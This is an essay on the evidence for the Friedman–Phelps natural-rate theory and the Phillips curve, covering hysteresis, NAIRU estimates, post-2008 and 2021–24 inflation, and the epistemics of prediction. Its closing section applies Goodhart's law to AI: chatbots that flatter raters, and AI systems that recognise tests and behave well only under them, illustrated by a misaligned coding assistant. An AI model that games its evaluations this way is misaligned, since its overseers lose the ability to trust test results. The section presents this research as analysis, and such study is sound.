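Studies of individual workers add some support. In American surveys from 1994 to 2012, 55 per cent of people who had been out of work for less than 27 weeks had a job fifteen months later, compared with 40 per cent of those who had been out of work for longer. Another study found that the two groups had similar work histories two years earlier, which is some evidence against the explanation that employers hire the best candidates first. Danny Yagan followed Americans through the recession of 2007–2009 and found that, for each extra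 percentage point of local unemployment, a person was 0.4 percentage points less likely to be working in 2015.

Blanchard argues that economists should ask how long such effects last, since even standard models imply that a monetary squeeze lowers what the economy can produce for a while. Firms invest less in a recession, for instance, so they have less equipment afterwards. He writes the possibilities as

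potential output next year = a × potential output this year + b × (output − potential output) this year

with potential output measured as a deviation from its long-run path. Friedman's claim means that b is zero. If b is 0.1 and a is 0.9, a slump that holds output 1 per cent below potential for a year lowers potential output by 0.1 per cent the next year, 0.09 per cent the year after, and so on. Those later losses add up to another 1 per cent of a year's output, so the slump costs twice as much as it first appears to. If a is one, the damage never fades.

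A deep recession may do damage that an equally large boom cannot repair, even though in principle the boom would bring equal gains. This is because long-term unemployment grows more than in proportion to total unemployment.

Some critics reject the natural rate altogether. Farmer (2013), in *The Natural Rate Hypothesis*, argues that the data do not show unemployment returning to such a rate, and builds a model in which investors' confidence helps determine where the economy settles. Richard Lipsey, who explained the original curve in 1960, has argued that inflation can be steady across a band of unemployment rates rather than at a single one.

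Hysteresis does not by itself restore the old trade-off between inflation and unemployment, however. Palley (2018), in *Recovering Keynesian Phillips Curve Theory*, points out that in the model where insiders set wages, only surprise changes in monetary policy have lasting effects. To establish a usable trade-off, a critic still has to show that the coefficient on expected inflation is less than one. The European evidence therefore weakens Friedman's claim that demand does not affect the natural rate, but not his claim about expected inflation.

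### The NAIRU in the 1990s

Policy-makers who accepted the theory needed to estimate the natural rate. From the 1970s, economists estimated the NAIRU, the non-accelerating inflation rate of unemployment, by looking for the unemployment rate at which inflation had held steady. Friedman had said, correctly, that nobody could estimate the natural rate accurately. Vansteenberghe reports that in 1997 Douglas Staiger, Stock and Watson calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.3 to 7.3 per cent for the American NAIRU at the time.

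That range matters a lot for the next few years, when unemployment fell from 4.9 per cent in 1997 to 4.0 per cent in 2000. Suppose that, as in the late 1960s, a year with unemployment one point below the NAIRU adds about half a point to inflation.

| If the NAIRU was | Change in inflation the theory implies, 1996–2000 |
|---|---|
| 7.3% | up by nearly 6 points |
| 5.8% | up by nearly 3 points |
| 4.3% | almost none |

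Inflation outside food and energy fell slightly, from 2.7 to 2.4 per cent. A NAIRU estimate of 5.8 per cent, the middle of the range, was badly wrong, but an estimate at the bottom of the range was consistent with this fall. Because the theory can fit either a rise or a fall in inflation, it gives a central bank little help in deciding when to raise interest rates.

Forecasts based on the NAIRU also did poorly. In 2001 Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian found that none of them beat the simple guess that next year's inflation would equal last year's. Economists also struggled to estimate the gap between the economy's output and its capacity. In 2002 Athanasios Orphanides and Simon van Norden found that later revisions to these estimates were as large as the gaps themselves, mainly because economists cannot estimate the current trend reliably until they have more years of data.

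### The deflation that did not come

The recession that began at the end of 2007 was a harder test, because unemployment was so high that the exact NAIRU hardly mattered. American unemployment averaged 9.3 per cent in 2009, 9.6 per cent in 2010 and 8.9 per cent in 2011, and was still 7.4 per cent in 2013. Even if the NAIRU was as high as 6 per cent, the half-point rule implies that inflation should have fallen by 6 or 7 points from 2009 to 2013, from about 2 per cent to severe deflation.

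Inflation excluding food and energy fell no lower than 1.0 per cent, in 2010, and was 1.8 per cent in 2013. The opposite puzzle followed when unemployment dropped to 3.7 per cent in 2019 and inflation barely rose. Stock and Watson calculated that each percentage point of unemployment above the natural rate changed inflation by only 0.03 of a point a year between 2000 and early 2019, compared with 0.67 before 1984.

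To trace the change, Blanchard estimates a simple equation over successive fifteen-year periods, relating inflation to unemployment and the previous year's inflation. The coefficient on past inflation starts near zero, rises to about one in the 1970s, stays there for a long time and then falls back to about zero. By the 2010s, high unemployment was associated with low inflation, as on Phillips's original curve, and no longer with falling inflation.

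This apparent defeat for Friedman is consistent with footnote 5 of his address, where he predicted an ordinary Phillips curve wherever inflation has long been steady. American inflation had been near 2 per cent since the 1990s. Economists call expectations anchored when people's forecasts of long-run inflation stay near the central bank's target whatever inflation does this year. In the surveys that Hazell and colleagues use, long-run forecasts have been extremely stable since 1998. With anchored forecasts and the small slope they estimate from the states, they find almost no missing deflation after 2008 and no missing inflation in the late 1990s or late 2010s.

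The expectations argument still holds, but the accelerationist prediction does not follow from it alone. Unemployment above the natural rate makes inflation fall further each year only if each year's low inflation leads people to lower their forecasts for the next, and after 2008 people did not lower their forecasts in this way.

Blanchard offers two possible reasons why it did not, and which one is right matters for policy. People may trust the central bank to return inflation to its target, but that trust would disappear if the bank began using inflation to create jobs. Or people may ignore low inflation because it hardly affects them. In that case, the central bank could lower unemployment and let inflation rise a little without anyone changing their forecasts, as long as inflation stayed too low for people to notice.

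Blanchard compared surveys of professionals and consumers from 1996 to 2016 to see whether their expectations more likely reflected trust in the central bank or inattention to inflation. When inflation outside food and energy rose by a point, professionals raised their inflation forecasts for the next year by about 0.55 of a point, while consumers did not raise theirs. Consumers did respond to the more visible swings in food and petrol prices. The professionals' answers were consistent with trust in the central bank, and the consumers' answers with inattention. Firms set most prices, but Blanchard had no comparable survey of firms, so the question remains open.

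### How good policy hides the curve

Vansteenberghe gives special weight to a different explanation for the flat curve, from Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro. They argue that a central bank that does its job well removes the evidence of a Phillips curve. Suppose expected inflation is anchored at 2 per cent, the natural rate of unemployment is 5 per cent, and each point of unemployment above that rate lowers inflation by half a point. If demand is about to rise, the bank raises interest rates and prevents the boom. Unemployment stays at 5 per cent and inflation at 2 per cent every year, so a chart of the two shows a single dot rather than a sloping curve.

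Supply shocks make things worse, because the bank typically lets each one affect both inflation and unemployment:

| Shock to prices | Unemployment the bank allows (%) | Inflation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 points | 4 | 0.5 |
| None | 5 | 2.0 |
| +2 points | 6 | 3.5 |

The true curve slopes down in every row, but a line through these points slopes upwards because it reflects the central bank's policy. A researcher who mistook that line for the Phillips curve would conclude that unemployment raises inflation. This problem is related to the Lucas critique, except that here firms and workers behave as before.

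This point explains why economists should not treat a flat line in national data as proof that the Phillips curve has disappeared. It also explains why regional data help, since the Federal Reserve cannot set different interest rates for Texas and Illinois. But it explains little about 2009 to 2013. Unemployment of 9 per cent shows that policy had not offset the slump, so the effect on inflation should have been clear. A modest slope and anchored expectations explain those years better.

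### Inflation from 2021 to 2024

After the curve had seemed nearly flat for two decades, American inflation rose faster than at any time since the 1970s. The Federal Reserve raised its interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5 per cent in 2023. Many economists thought bringing inflation down would require a serious recession. In June 2022 Summers said it would take five years of unemployment above 5 per cent, or one year at 10 per cent.

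That forecast was wrong. Michaillat and Saez (2024), in *Beveridgean Phillips Curve*, which they revised in September 2026, follow the episode using the number of job vacancies for each unemployed person. They treat the labour market as being at full employment when there is one vacancy per unemployed person. With u for the unemployment rate and v for vacancies as a share of the labour force, the unemployment rate at that point is

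u* = √(u × v)

In the spring of 2022 unemployment was about 3.5 per cent and there were two vacancies for each unemployed person, so the vacancy rate, v, was about 7 per cent and u* was about 5 per cent. The table shows, in percentage points, how far unemployment was from u* and how far inflation was from the Federal Reserve's 2 per cent target.

| Quarter | Unemployment minus u* | Inflation minus target |
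|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Spring 2020 | +6.4 | −1.4 |
| Spring 2022 | −1.5 | +4.9 |
| Summer 2024 | −0.1 | +0.4 |

These figures are a sharp test of the accelerationist prediction because Michaillat and Saez's u*, unlike most estimates of the natural rate, uses no inflation data. By their measure, unemployment was below u* from the middle of 2021 to the end of 2024, so inflation should have kept rising until then, but it fell from the middle of 2022. Their u* is the unemployment rate that wastes the least labour, which is not exactly Friedman's natural rate. Unless supply shocks help explain the fall in inflation, though, the prediction could be right only if Friedman's rate was well below 4 per cent.

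The theory's other half did better. Long-run expectations stayed slightly above 2 per cent, and inflation returned towards that level once its temporary causes faded. Economists still disagree about what those causes were.

### Tight labour markets or broken supply chains

Michaillat and Saez attribute the curve's shape to the labour market. In their model, inflation rises roughly in line with the number of vacancies per unemployed person. As that number rises, unemployment falls by less and less, because fewer people are left to hire. The resulting Phillips curve is steep at low unemployment and flat at high unemployment, much like the one Phillips drew. Inflation is 6.4 per cent when unemployment is 3 per cent, 2 per cent when it is 4.5 per cent, and zero when it is 7 per cent.

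With a curve of that shape, inflation can fall without a large rise in unemployment. When vacancies are plentiful, employers can respond to weaker demand by withdrawing job advertisements instead of dismissing staff. In American data, the unemployment rate multiplied by the vacancy rate stays roughly constant for years at a time, a relation called the Beveridge curve. Halving the number of vacancies per unemployed person therefore multiplies unemployment by the square root of two, or about 1.4. A fall from two vacancies per unemployed person to one should have raised unemployment from 3.5 to 5.0 per cent. By July 2025 the ratio was back to about one, but unemployment was only 4.3 per cent, because firms and workers were also finding each other more easily as the disruption of the pandemic wore off.

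The model's fit is impressive because Michaillat and Saez did not choose its slope to match the inflation of those years. They took the cost of changing prices from a study of one industrial firm. But the slope also depends on how heavily people discount the future, and they assume a rate of 43 per cent a year, based on laboratory experiments. At 10 per cent, their equations would make the curve about four times as steep. The data they compare the model with cover only five years and are not adjusted for supply shocks.

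Supply shocks were large. Vansteenberghe reports that Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Blanchard traced most of the inflation to shocks that raised prices relative to wages. Their wage equation, estimated on earlier data, predicted wages after 2019 reasonably well, and they found no sign of an extra effect when vacancies outnumbered the unemployed. On this account, inflation fell mainly because the shocks ended.

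A third group, Paul Beaudry, Chenyu Hou and Franck Portier, think the old, nearly flat curve still fits when researchers include households' and firms' short-run inflation expectations. They call the evidence for a bend "very fragile". In data for American cities, the bend disappears once they control for changes common to all the cities. Ricardo Reis has replied that the bend remains but is smaller.

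In a 2026 study of eighteen euro-area countries, Fabian Faber and Gabriel Züllig found that the Phillips curve is markedly steeper when labour markets are tight, but that most of the inflation after the pandemic had other causes. A similar explanation seems most likely for the United States. Supply shocks explain much of the rise and fall in inflation, a tight labour market probably added to the rise, and anchored expectations kept high inflation from persisting as it had in the 1970s.

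### Current estimates of the curve

No single figure for the slope has replaced the 1960 menu. Vansteenberghe, whose survey runs to October 2026, concludes that economists have settled the sign of the relation and, for the years since central banks adopted inflation targets, its rough size. They have not found a slope that would stay the same if the central bank changed its policy, which is the slope needed to choose a policy.

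The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Comparisons of American states give a small estimate of unemployment's effect on local prices. Régis Barnichon and Geert Mesters used past changes in monetary policy as a source of changes in demand, and found that each additional percentage point of unemployment lowered inflation by 0.42 percentage points between 1969 and 2007, considerably more than conventional methods suggest. A study of Belgian firms found that prices respond strongly to costs, but costs respond only weakly to demand. The relation between unemployment and wages, which Phillips plotted, has held up better than the one between unemployment and prices.

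### Which claims survived

| Claim of 1967–68 | Record since 1979 |
|---|---|
| Expected inflation passes fully into actual inflation | Survived, with long-run expectations mattering most |
| High, steady inflation does not keep unemployment low | Survived for high inflation, uncertain for very low inflation |
| Lowering inflation costs only temporary unemployment | Held in the United States, doubtful in Europe |
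| Monetary policy cannot change the natural rate | Needs amendment, because slumps can raise it for years |
| Inflation keeps rising below the natural rate and keeps falling above it | Failed as a general rule, true only when people forecast from recent inflation |

Blanchard judged the evidence against the natural rate "suggestive but not conclusive", and advised central banks to keep the theory as their starting point while giving some weight to the alternatives. Evidence since then has strengthened his case against automatic acceleration. It has added little on hysteresis, because unemployment fell so quickly after the pandemic.

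Friedman and Phelps's original claim, that a little steady inflation cannot permanently raise employment, has not been cleanly tested at low inflation rates. Palley thinks a lasting trade-off existed before 1974 and after 1992, but that between those years inflation was driven by workers and firms fighting over their shares of income. In Michaillat and Saez's model, too, inflation can be steady at any unemployment rate, so the NAIRU has no meaning. But they get that result by assuming that people regard the central bank's target as normal. If people come to regard 4 per cent inflation as normal instead of 2 per cent, the whole curve moves up by two points, as Friedman predicted. Testing whether people's expectations would shift in this way would require a central bank to deliberately hold inflation above its target for years.

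## What made the argument credible before the evidence arrived

An economist reading Friedman's and Phelps's papers in the spring of 1968 needed a good reason to trust their theoretical argument over the data, because American inflation and unemployment figures for the decade lay close to a smooth curve. The economist John Cochrane, who replotted the figures for the fiftieth anniversary of Friedman's address, finds the correlation far stronger than the evidence behind many current beliefs about monetary policy.

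Six features of the argument might have persuaded such a reader. We can judge how much each one matters by removing it and checking whether the main conclusion, that steady inflation cannot keep unemployment low, still follows.

| Feature | Does the conclusion follow without it? |
|---|---|
| People care about real amounts, not nominal ones | No, because wages and prices could lag behind expected inflation for ever |
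| People do not repeat the same costly mistake for ever | No, because steady inflation could go on surprising them |
| An explanation of why the old data looked stable | Yes, but the British record would count against it |
| Support from cases outside the usual range | Yes, but with less reason to trust the premises |
| Two derivations, one verbal and one mathematical | Yes, but with more risk of a hidden slip |
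| A conditional claim about direction that events could refute | Yes, but nobody could have found out whether it was right |

### The two premises about people

Cochrane reduces the argument to two points: nobody has a reason to work or produce more if wages and prices rise together, and inflation cannot fool people forever.

A reader in 1968 could check the premise about real amounts with simple arithmetic. In Brazil, people had expected prices to rise by 75 per cent a year. If wages rose by only 45 per cent of expected inflation, the figure Gordon later estimated, they would have risen by 34 per cent. Workers would have lost about a quarter of their purchasing power in one year and more than 40 per cent in two. It is hard to believe they would have accepted this for long.

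At 3 per cent expected inflation, workers with the same coefficient lose only 1.6 per cent of their real pay a year. If rising productivity would otherwise raise real pay by 2.5 per cent, they still end the year slightly better off and may never notice the loss. The premise was therefore close to certain for high inflation but only probable for the low rates American policy-makers were considering.

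The premise about mistakes has the same weakness, because people have much less reason to correct an error that costs them 1 per cent of their pay than one that costs them a quarter of it.

### How little the conclusion assumes about expectations

Neither premise specifies how people forecast inflation. After adding expected inflation to his price equation, Phelps noted that he had so far made "no assumption of any kind" about how people form expectations.

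Rearranging the modern form of his equation shows why the forecasting rule matters so little for the long run:

u* − u = (π − πᵉ) / b

Unemployment (u) is below the natural rate (u*) only while inflation (π) is higher than people expected (πᵉ). Suppose the natural rate is 5 per cent, b is 0.5, and the government raises inflation from zero to 1 per cent and keeps it there. The table shows unemployment, in per cent, under four assumptions about how people respond.

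| Year | Correct half their error each year | Correct a tenth each year | Understand the policy after one year | Never revise their forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

If people have adaptive expectations, unemployment returns gradually to 5 per cent, at a speed that depends on how much of their forecast error they correct. People with rational expectations are wrong only in the first year, when the policy surprises them. If the government had announced the policy and they had believed it, unemployment would not have fallen at all. The trade-off lasts only if people never revise their forecast, so a reader could accept the conclusion while being very unsure about how people forecast.

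The table also shows how little one can infer about timing from the argument. If people correct a tenth of their error each year, unemployment is still 0.8 percentage points below the natural rate after ten years. A government could reasonably think a reduction that lasts this long is worth having.

The accelerationist prediction depends much more on the rule people use to forecast inflation. To hold unemployment at 3 per cent, the government has to raise inflation by half a point a year if people correct half of their forecasting error each year, but by only a tenth of a point if they correct a tenth of it.

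### Stronger claims on weaker ground

A reader could doubt that the coefficient on expected inflation is exactly one, because many contracts and taxes are fixed in money terms and their effects might not fully cancel out.

Fortunately for the argument, a coefficient close to one has nearly the same practical consequences. If α is the coefficient, lowering unemployment permanently by one point raises steady inflation by b / (1 − α) points. With b at 0.5, this gives:

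| Coefficient on expected inflation | Permanent inflation added by each point of unemployment removed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 points |
| 0.45 | 0.9 points |
| 0.8 | 2.5 points |
| 0.9 | 5 points |
| 0.99 | 50 points |
| 1 | no steady rate exists |

With a coefficient of 0.9, a trade-off exists, but cutting unemployment from 5 to 3 per cent would mean permanent inflation of 10 per cent, which few governments would choose. The advice to policy-makers therefore holds if the coefficient is somewhat below one, but not if it is 0.45.

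Friedman gave even less support for the claim that demand cannot change the natural rate. He defined the rate to separate real causes from monetary ones, but a definition cannot show that the two are separate in practice. Samuelson and Solow had suggested in 1960 that long spells without work might make people harder to employ, so a well-read economist had a specific reason to doubt the claim. If they were right, a slump could raise the natural rate, but steady, fully expected inflation would still create no jobs.

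The time scale was the weakest part of the argument, since Friedman offered his estimate that adjustment would take decades only as a personal judgment. Cochrane points out that this estimate is also hard to reconcile with Friedman's claim that a central bank can hold interest rates down only briefly. If lenders take decades to expect more inflation, a central bank might be able to hold rates down for decades.

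### Haavelmo's car

A reader who accepted both premises still had to explain why the Phillips curve had fitted so well for so long. The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo had published a general answer in 1944. According to Hoover (2012), in *On the Reception of Haavelmo's Econometric Thought*, economists widely regard his work as the foundation of modern econometrics but interpret it in very different ways.

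Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, imagined testing a car on a flat, dry road. The tests might give a very accurate relation between pressure on the throttle and the car's top speed, which a driver could use to travel at a chosen speed. But the driver would learn nothing from it about how the engine works, and the relation could "break down at any time" if any part of the car changed.

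Haavelmo therefore wrote that the relation has very little autonomy, a term he took from the economist Ragnar Frisch. A relation is autonomous to the extent that it still holds when other parts of the system change. The laws of friction and thermodynamics are highly autonomous because they describe some parts of the car whatever happens to the others.

A relation can persist in past data without being autonomous. The relation between throttle and speed could hold for years if nobody drove the car uphill. Phillips's curve had held for decades, but he had fitted it to years without sustained inflation. The close match for the mid-1950s is harder to explain this way, because British prices had been rising since the war. That match was evidence against Friedman and Phelps, but only modest evidence, because it covered just five years and depended on Phillips's choice of lag.

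Haavelmo also distinguished a factor's potential influence from its factual influence. Its potential influence is how much the outcome would change if the factor changed. Its factual influence is how much of the variation in a particular set of data comes from it. If expected inflation passes fully into wages but stays near zero for decades, its potential influence is large and its factual influence is almost nil. An economist can then leave expected inflation out of the equation and fit the data almost as well. Haavelmo warned that economists who simplify in this way discard what they would need to explain a later "break" in the data.

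More years of data under the same policy would not have shown whether the prediction was right. As Vansteenberghe recounts, Sargent showed in 1976 that two equations can fit the same data equally well even though only one of them would still hold after a change of policy.

The concept of autonomy shows why a good fit was weak evidence for a permanent trade-off. If both sides would expect a good fit while prices are stable, finding one gives no reason to favour either. The concept does not prove Friedman and Phelps right, however. Haavelmo thought that any relation might depend on a still more basic one, and he called the search for autonomous relations "an art". Friedman's candidate was the natural rate, and unemployment in Europe in the 1980s suggests that it was not fully autonomous either.

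### Evidence from other countries and markets

The best evidence available in 1968 came from places where inflation or policy had been unusual. Brazil was one example. Another was that governments had tried and failed to keep interest rates low after the war. In 1945 E. A. Goldenweiser, the research director of the Federal Reserve Board, wrote that the United States would have to adjust to a 2½ per cent return on safe long-term lending. By 1953 the Federal Reserve had formally dropped its policy of supporting bond prices.

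Friedman told his audience that "essentially the same theoretical analysis" covered interest rates and unemployment, so anyone who had watched the interest-rate policy fail had already seen this kind of reasoning succeed once. But wage earners might not respond to inflation as lenders had. Even if they did, the effect might be slow, because Irving Fisher had estimated that interest rates took several decades to adjust fully to inflation.

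A reader could also have made a rough version of the comparison between countries that Lucas published in 1973. It would have been good evidence against a large, permanent gain in jobs from higher inflation, but weaker evidence about the effect of an extra 2 per cent inflation in the United States.

### What the second derivation added

Friedman and Phelps did not cite each other. Mankiw and Reis think the intellectual climate of the time probably led both men in the same direction. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence for the prediction than if they had had different influences, because shared influences could have led them both to the same mistake.

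A second derivation mainly protects against errors of reasoning. Suppose each argument has a 20 per cent chance of containing a fatal error, and the errors are independent. The chance that both arguments fail is then 4 per cent. But both men assumed that people allow fully for the inflation they expect. If there is a 30 per cent chance that this assumption is false, that chance stays the same however many people derive the conclusion from it.

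A reader who noticed the contradiction in Friedman's account of wages could still turn to Phelps's equations, which reach the same result without the contradictory step. The equations also made the assumptions easier to examine one by one. Phelps was least sure of his function linking employment to inflation, but the conclusion requires only that the function make actual inflation equal expected inflation at only one level of employment.

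### Prediction, accommodation and severe tests

Philosophers of science have long debated whether it matters that a theory came before the evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), the early literature called a consequence of a theory a prediction if nobody had verified it when the theory was built, and an accommodation if somebody had. Predictivism is the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it. Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988) lists Leibniz, Huygens and Popper among its supporters.

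One reason to favour predictions over explanations of known data is the risk of overfitting. A theorist who already knows the data can keep adding parts to a theory until it fits the data, including their accidental features. By this standard, Friedman and Phelps's explanation of the old curve deserved little credit by itself, because they already knew the data it explained. Their claim about what would happen if inflation stayed high was a prediction, since neither man could have adjusted it to fit the 1970s.

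A bolder prediction also proves more when it succeeds. In *The Paradox of Predictivism*, Barnes imagines a stranger who makes a long and precise set of predictions about someone's life, all of which come true. Barnes calls this a "glorious" prediction, and its success would give some support even to the strange hypothesis that she is clairvoyant. Friedman's address contained nothing so precise, and several economists had already made the point about expectations.

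Popper called a test severe if a false theory would probably fail it. Friedman and Phelps's prediction could have failed. If American inflation had settled at 4 or 5 per cent and unemployment had stayed near 3.5 per cent throughout the 1970s, their theory would have been very hard to defend. They could have replied that the natural rate had fallen, but that would have become less convincing every year.

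Oil and food price shocks made the 1970s a weaker test of Friedman and Phelps's theory. Suppose a reader in 1968 gives the theory an even chance of being right. If it is right, there is a 90 per cent chance that a decade of higher inflation will bring no fall in average unemployment. If there is a lasting trade-off between inflation and unemployment, the chance is 20 per cent. Seeing no fall should then raise the reader's confidence in the theory from 50 to 82 per cent. But supply shocks can raise unemployment even if a trade-off exists. If they increase the chance of seeing no fall under a trade-off from 20 to 60 per cent, the same observation raises confidence only to 60 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why the upward shift of the curve before 1973 is better evidence than the more famous stagflation after it.

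### Other predictions in the same address

Economists remember this prediction because it came true. Mankiw and Reis call the stagflation of the 1970s "one of the greatest successes of out-of-sample forecasting by a macroeconomist", and Cochrane compares Friedman's address to the home run that the baseball player Babe Ruth supposedly announced before hitting it. Economists seldom mention the warnings that did not come true, such as the 1958 claim that creeping inflation could not be kept slow. Without a count of the failures, one success is little evidence of how reliable this kind of argument usually is.

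Friedman's other claims in the address are a fairer sample, because he made them at the same time and by similar reasoning, and they did less well. He argued that a central bank could not hold interest rates down for long without causing ever faster inflation. Cochrane points out that the Federal Reserve kept its rate near zero for years after 2008 while bank reserves grew from about $10 billion to $3,000 billion, and inflation hardly moved. Japan's rate had been near zero for about 25 years.

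A defender of Friedman can reply that the natural rate of interest had also fallen close to zero, so the central banks were not holding rates below it. That may be right, but it relies on another natural rate that nobody can observe. Cochrane was writing in 2018, and the evidence against Friedman's claim has weakened since then because inflation jumped in 2021 with American rates still near zero, although supply shocks caused much of that inflation.

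Friedman also doubted that a central bank could control the price level directly, because its actions affect prices after a long and variable delay. He acknowledged that better knowledge might change this, and apparently it did. Mankiw and Reis note that prices in the euro area rose by 38 per cent between the end of 1998 and the end of 2016, while inflation of exactly 2 per cent a year would have raised them by 42 per cent. They think economists today would disagree most strongly with his advice to make the money supply grow at a steady rate.

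Mankiw and Reis also describe a later success for the same style of argument. In 2005, they and Laurence Ball warned that newer versions of the Phillips curve would break down because those versions did not let expectations adjust to a new policy, and the curve shifted again in the following decade. However, Mankiw and Reis are judging their own forecast, and a prediction that a relation will break down is easier to satisfy than Friedman's, which included the direction of the change.

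### The inflation that did not return

Friedman's dated forecasts provide another check, and those he made in the late 1970s were very accurate. Nelson (2025), in *Milton Friedman and the Second Wave of the Great Inflation, 1976–1980*, reports that in December 1976 Friedman expected inflation to reach its low point around February 1977. The low point came that December. In mid-1978 he thought inflation would probably next peak at between 10 and 13 per cent, most likely in late 1979. It peaked in the first quarter of 1980, slightly above that range on the consumer price index.

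Government economists believed the economy had plenty of room to expand. The official estimate for early 1977 put output 9 per cent below capacity. Later researchers found that this severely overestimated the slack. Friedman avoided this error by forecasting from money growth instead.

The same approach failed badly a few years later, when Friedman repeatedly predicted from 1982 to 1985 that inflation would return. The outcomes in the table are annual averages.

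| When he made the forecast | What he predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 8 per cent inflation in 1983 | 3.2 per cent |
| July 1983 | The country would be fortunate to avoid both double-digit inflation and a recession in 1984 | 4.3 per cent inflation and no recession |
| December 1983 | A real threat of recession in the first half of 1984 | Exceptionally strong growth in the first quarter |
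| April 1984 | 8 to 10 per cent inflation in 1985 | 3.6 per cent |
| November 1985 | Higher inflation in 1986 than in 1985 | A fall to 1.9 per cent |

These forecasts relied on velocity, the number of times a year that the average dollar is spent. Approximately,

inflation = money growth + velocity growth − growth of real output

Early in 1982 Friedman began to rely almost entirely on M1, a measure of money that is mainly cash and current accounts. Its velocity had been rising by about 3 per cent a year. He knew that inflation had caused much of this rise, and guessed that with stable prices velocity would still grow by about 1.5 per cent. If money grows by 10 per cent and output by 4, that guess implies inflation of 7.5 per cent. If velocity instead falls by 2 per cent, inflation is 4 per cent.

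Velocity fell as inflation and interest rates came down, because people lost less by keeping money in current accounts and so kept more there. New kinds of account also changed what M1 measured. Benjamin Friedman (no relation to Milton) points out in *Lessons On Monetary Policy From The 1980's* (1988) that the fastest money growth since the Second World War lasted half a decade and coincided with the greatest post-war reduction in inflation.

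The Federal Reserve had given a warning in October 1982, when it put less weight on M1 because of the new accounts. Friedman dismissed such explanations as a familiar excuse for bad policy. But he had accepted a similar explanation in October 1972, five years after his address, when he wrote in *Newsweek* that the rapid money growth of the previous two years need not lead to inflation. He did not foresee the inflation of 1973 and 1974.

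Friedman went back to a broader measure of money in 1986. Three years later he told The Christian Science Monitor, for its article *Milton Friedman Says Inflation Heading Toward 1 Percent*, that his forecasting record was "not as good as I would like it to be".

Friedman's failed forecasts of the 1980s do not count directly against his 1967 argument, because he did not derive them, or his earlier successful forecasts, from the natural rate. In Haavelmo's terms, the trend in velocity had little autonomy, because it depended on high and rising inflation. Friedman went on using part of the trend after the Federal Reserve had brought inflation down. Cochrane remarks that the trend broke "in true Friedman spirit", since Friedman had warned in 1967 against relying on another correlation in the same way.

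## Comparison with verbal arguments about advanced AI

Friedman's trouble with velocity in the 1980s resembled a problem that Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, had described in 1975. Writing about monetary control, Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policy-makers try to use it for control. Goodhart's law is now better known in a later, broader wording, which *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

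AI researchers apply Goodhart's law to systems that learn from imperfect measures. For example, a chatbot trained to earn high ratings from users may learn to please them when it should correct them.

### From monetary control to machine learning

Goodhart himself helped apply the idea to machine learning in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), which studies models fitted to honestly reported data and then used on people who know about the model. Suppose a bank uses past records to predict whether applicants will repay a loan, and its model adds β points for each unit of some figure on the form. Raising the figure by m units takes effort that the applicant counts as a loss of m²/2 points. The applicant's best choice is m = β, which raises the prediction by β² without making repayment more likely, so doubling β quadruples the error.

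Researchers usually check such a model by cross-validation, fitting it to part of the data and testing it on the rest. Hennessy and Goodhart find that cross-validation does not detect this error, because both parts of the data predate the manipulation. Likewise, more American data from the 1950s would not have helped settle the dispute over the Phillips curve.

Machine-learning researchers also cite the Lucas critique when they study predictions that change behaviour. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) gives the example of inflation, where a forecast of high inflation may lead people to buy early and so push prices up. Chan considers scoring rules that normally reward an honest forecast. Suppose an expert believes an event has a 70 per cent chance, and the true chance moves a quarter of the way towards whatever the expert announces. Under one standard rule,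 the expert then scores best by announcing 80 per cent, which raises the true chance to 72.5 per cent.

Goodhart's law is not always true, however. Majka and El-Mhamdi treat a measure as the real goal plus an error, and ask what happens to the goal as the measure reaches extreme values. If the goal and the error are independent and both follow bell curves, with variances of 4 and 1, about four-fifths of a very high value of the measure comes from the goal. But if the error is occasionally enormous and the goal is not, the highest values come almost entirely from error. In one of their examples, the goal falls towards its minimum as the measure rises. Whether targeting a measure does harm therefore depends on its errors, which Goodhart's law leaves out.

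### Tests that a system can recognise

One AI argument has nearly the same form as Friedman and Phelps's. Developers test a system before release and assume it will behave similarly in use. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, set out when this assumption fails:

- The system acts as if it were choosing the best way to achieve some aim.
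- It can tell whether it is in a test.
- Only what happens in use affects the aim.

If developers release only AI systems that pass their tests, a system that can detect testing does best by behaving well in every test, whatever its aim is. Good results then give no information about how it will behave in use. The argument does not require the system to be conscious or have desires. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, contained software that detected emissions tests and lowered emissions during them.

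Kovařík and colleagues give a numerical example of the argument using an imaginary coding assistant. The assistant has a 50% chance of being misaligned, which here means that it would rather write code with security holes. The company runs 1,000 tests, releases the assistant only if the tests reveal no bad code, and then uses it 10,000 times. The last column is calculated from these assumptions using Bayes' rule.

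| Assumption about a misaligned assistant | Chance that it passes | Chance that an assistant which passes is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Writes bad code 1% of the time, in tests and in use | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Cannot recognise tests, and picks the best rate of bad code for its aim | 37% | 27% |
| Recognises every test | 100% | 50% |

In the middle row, the best rate is about one piece of bad code in a thousand, so an assistant that passes does harm about ten times in use, and testing works fairly well. In the bottom row, the company learns nothing from a thousand clean results.

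Adding tests does not always help. If some real tasks are unmistakably real, a misaligned assistant can behave perfectly until it sees one of them. Kovařík and colleagues call these models basic illustrations and warn against applying a result to cases where its assumptions fail.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, reaches a similar conclusion from statistics. Any set of tests is finite, and two systems with different aims may give identical results on every test. If systems can respond to signs that they are being tested, good results show only that a system complies under test conditions. Sargent made much the same point about economic equations in 1976.

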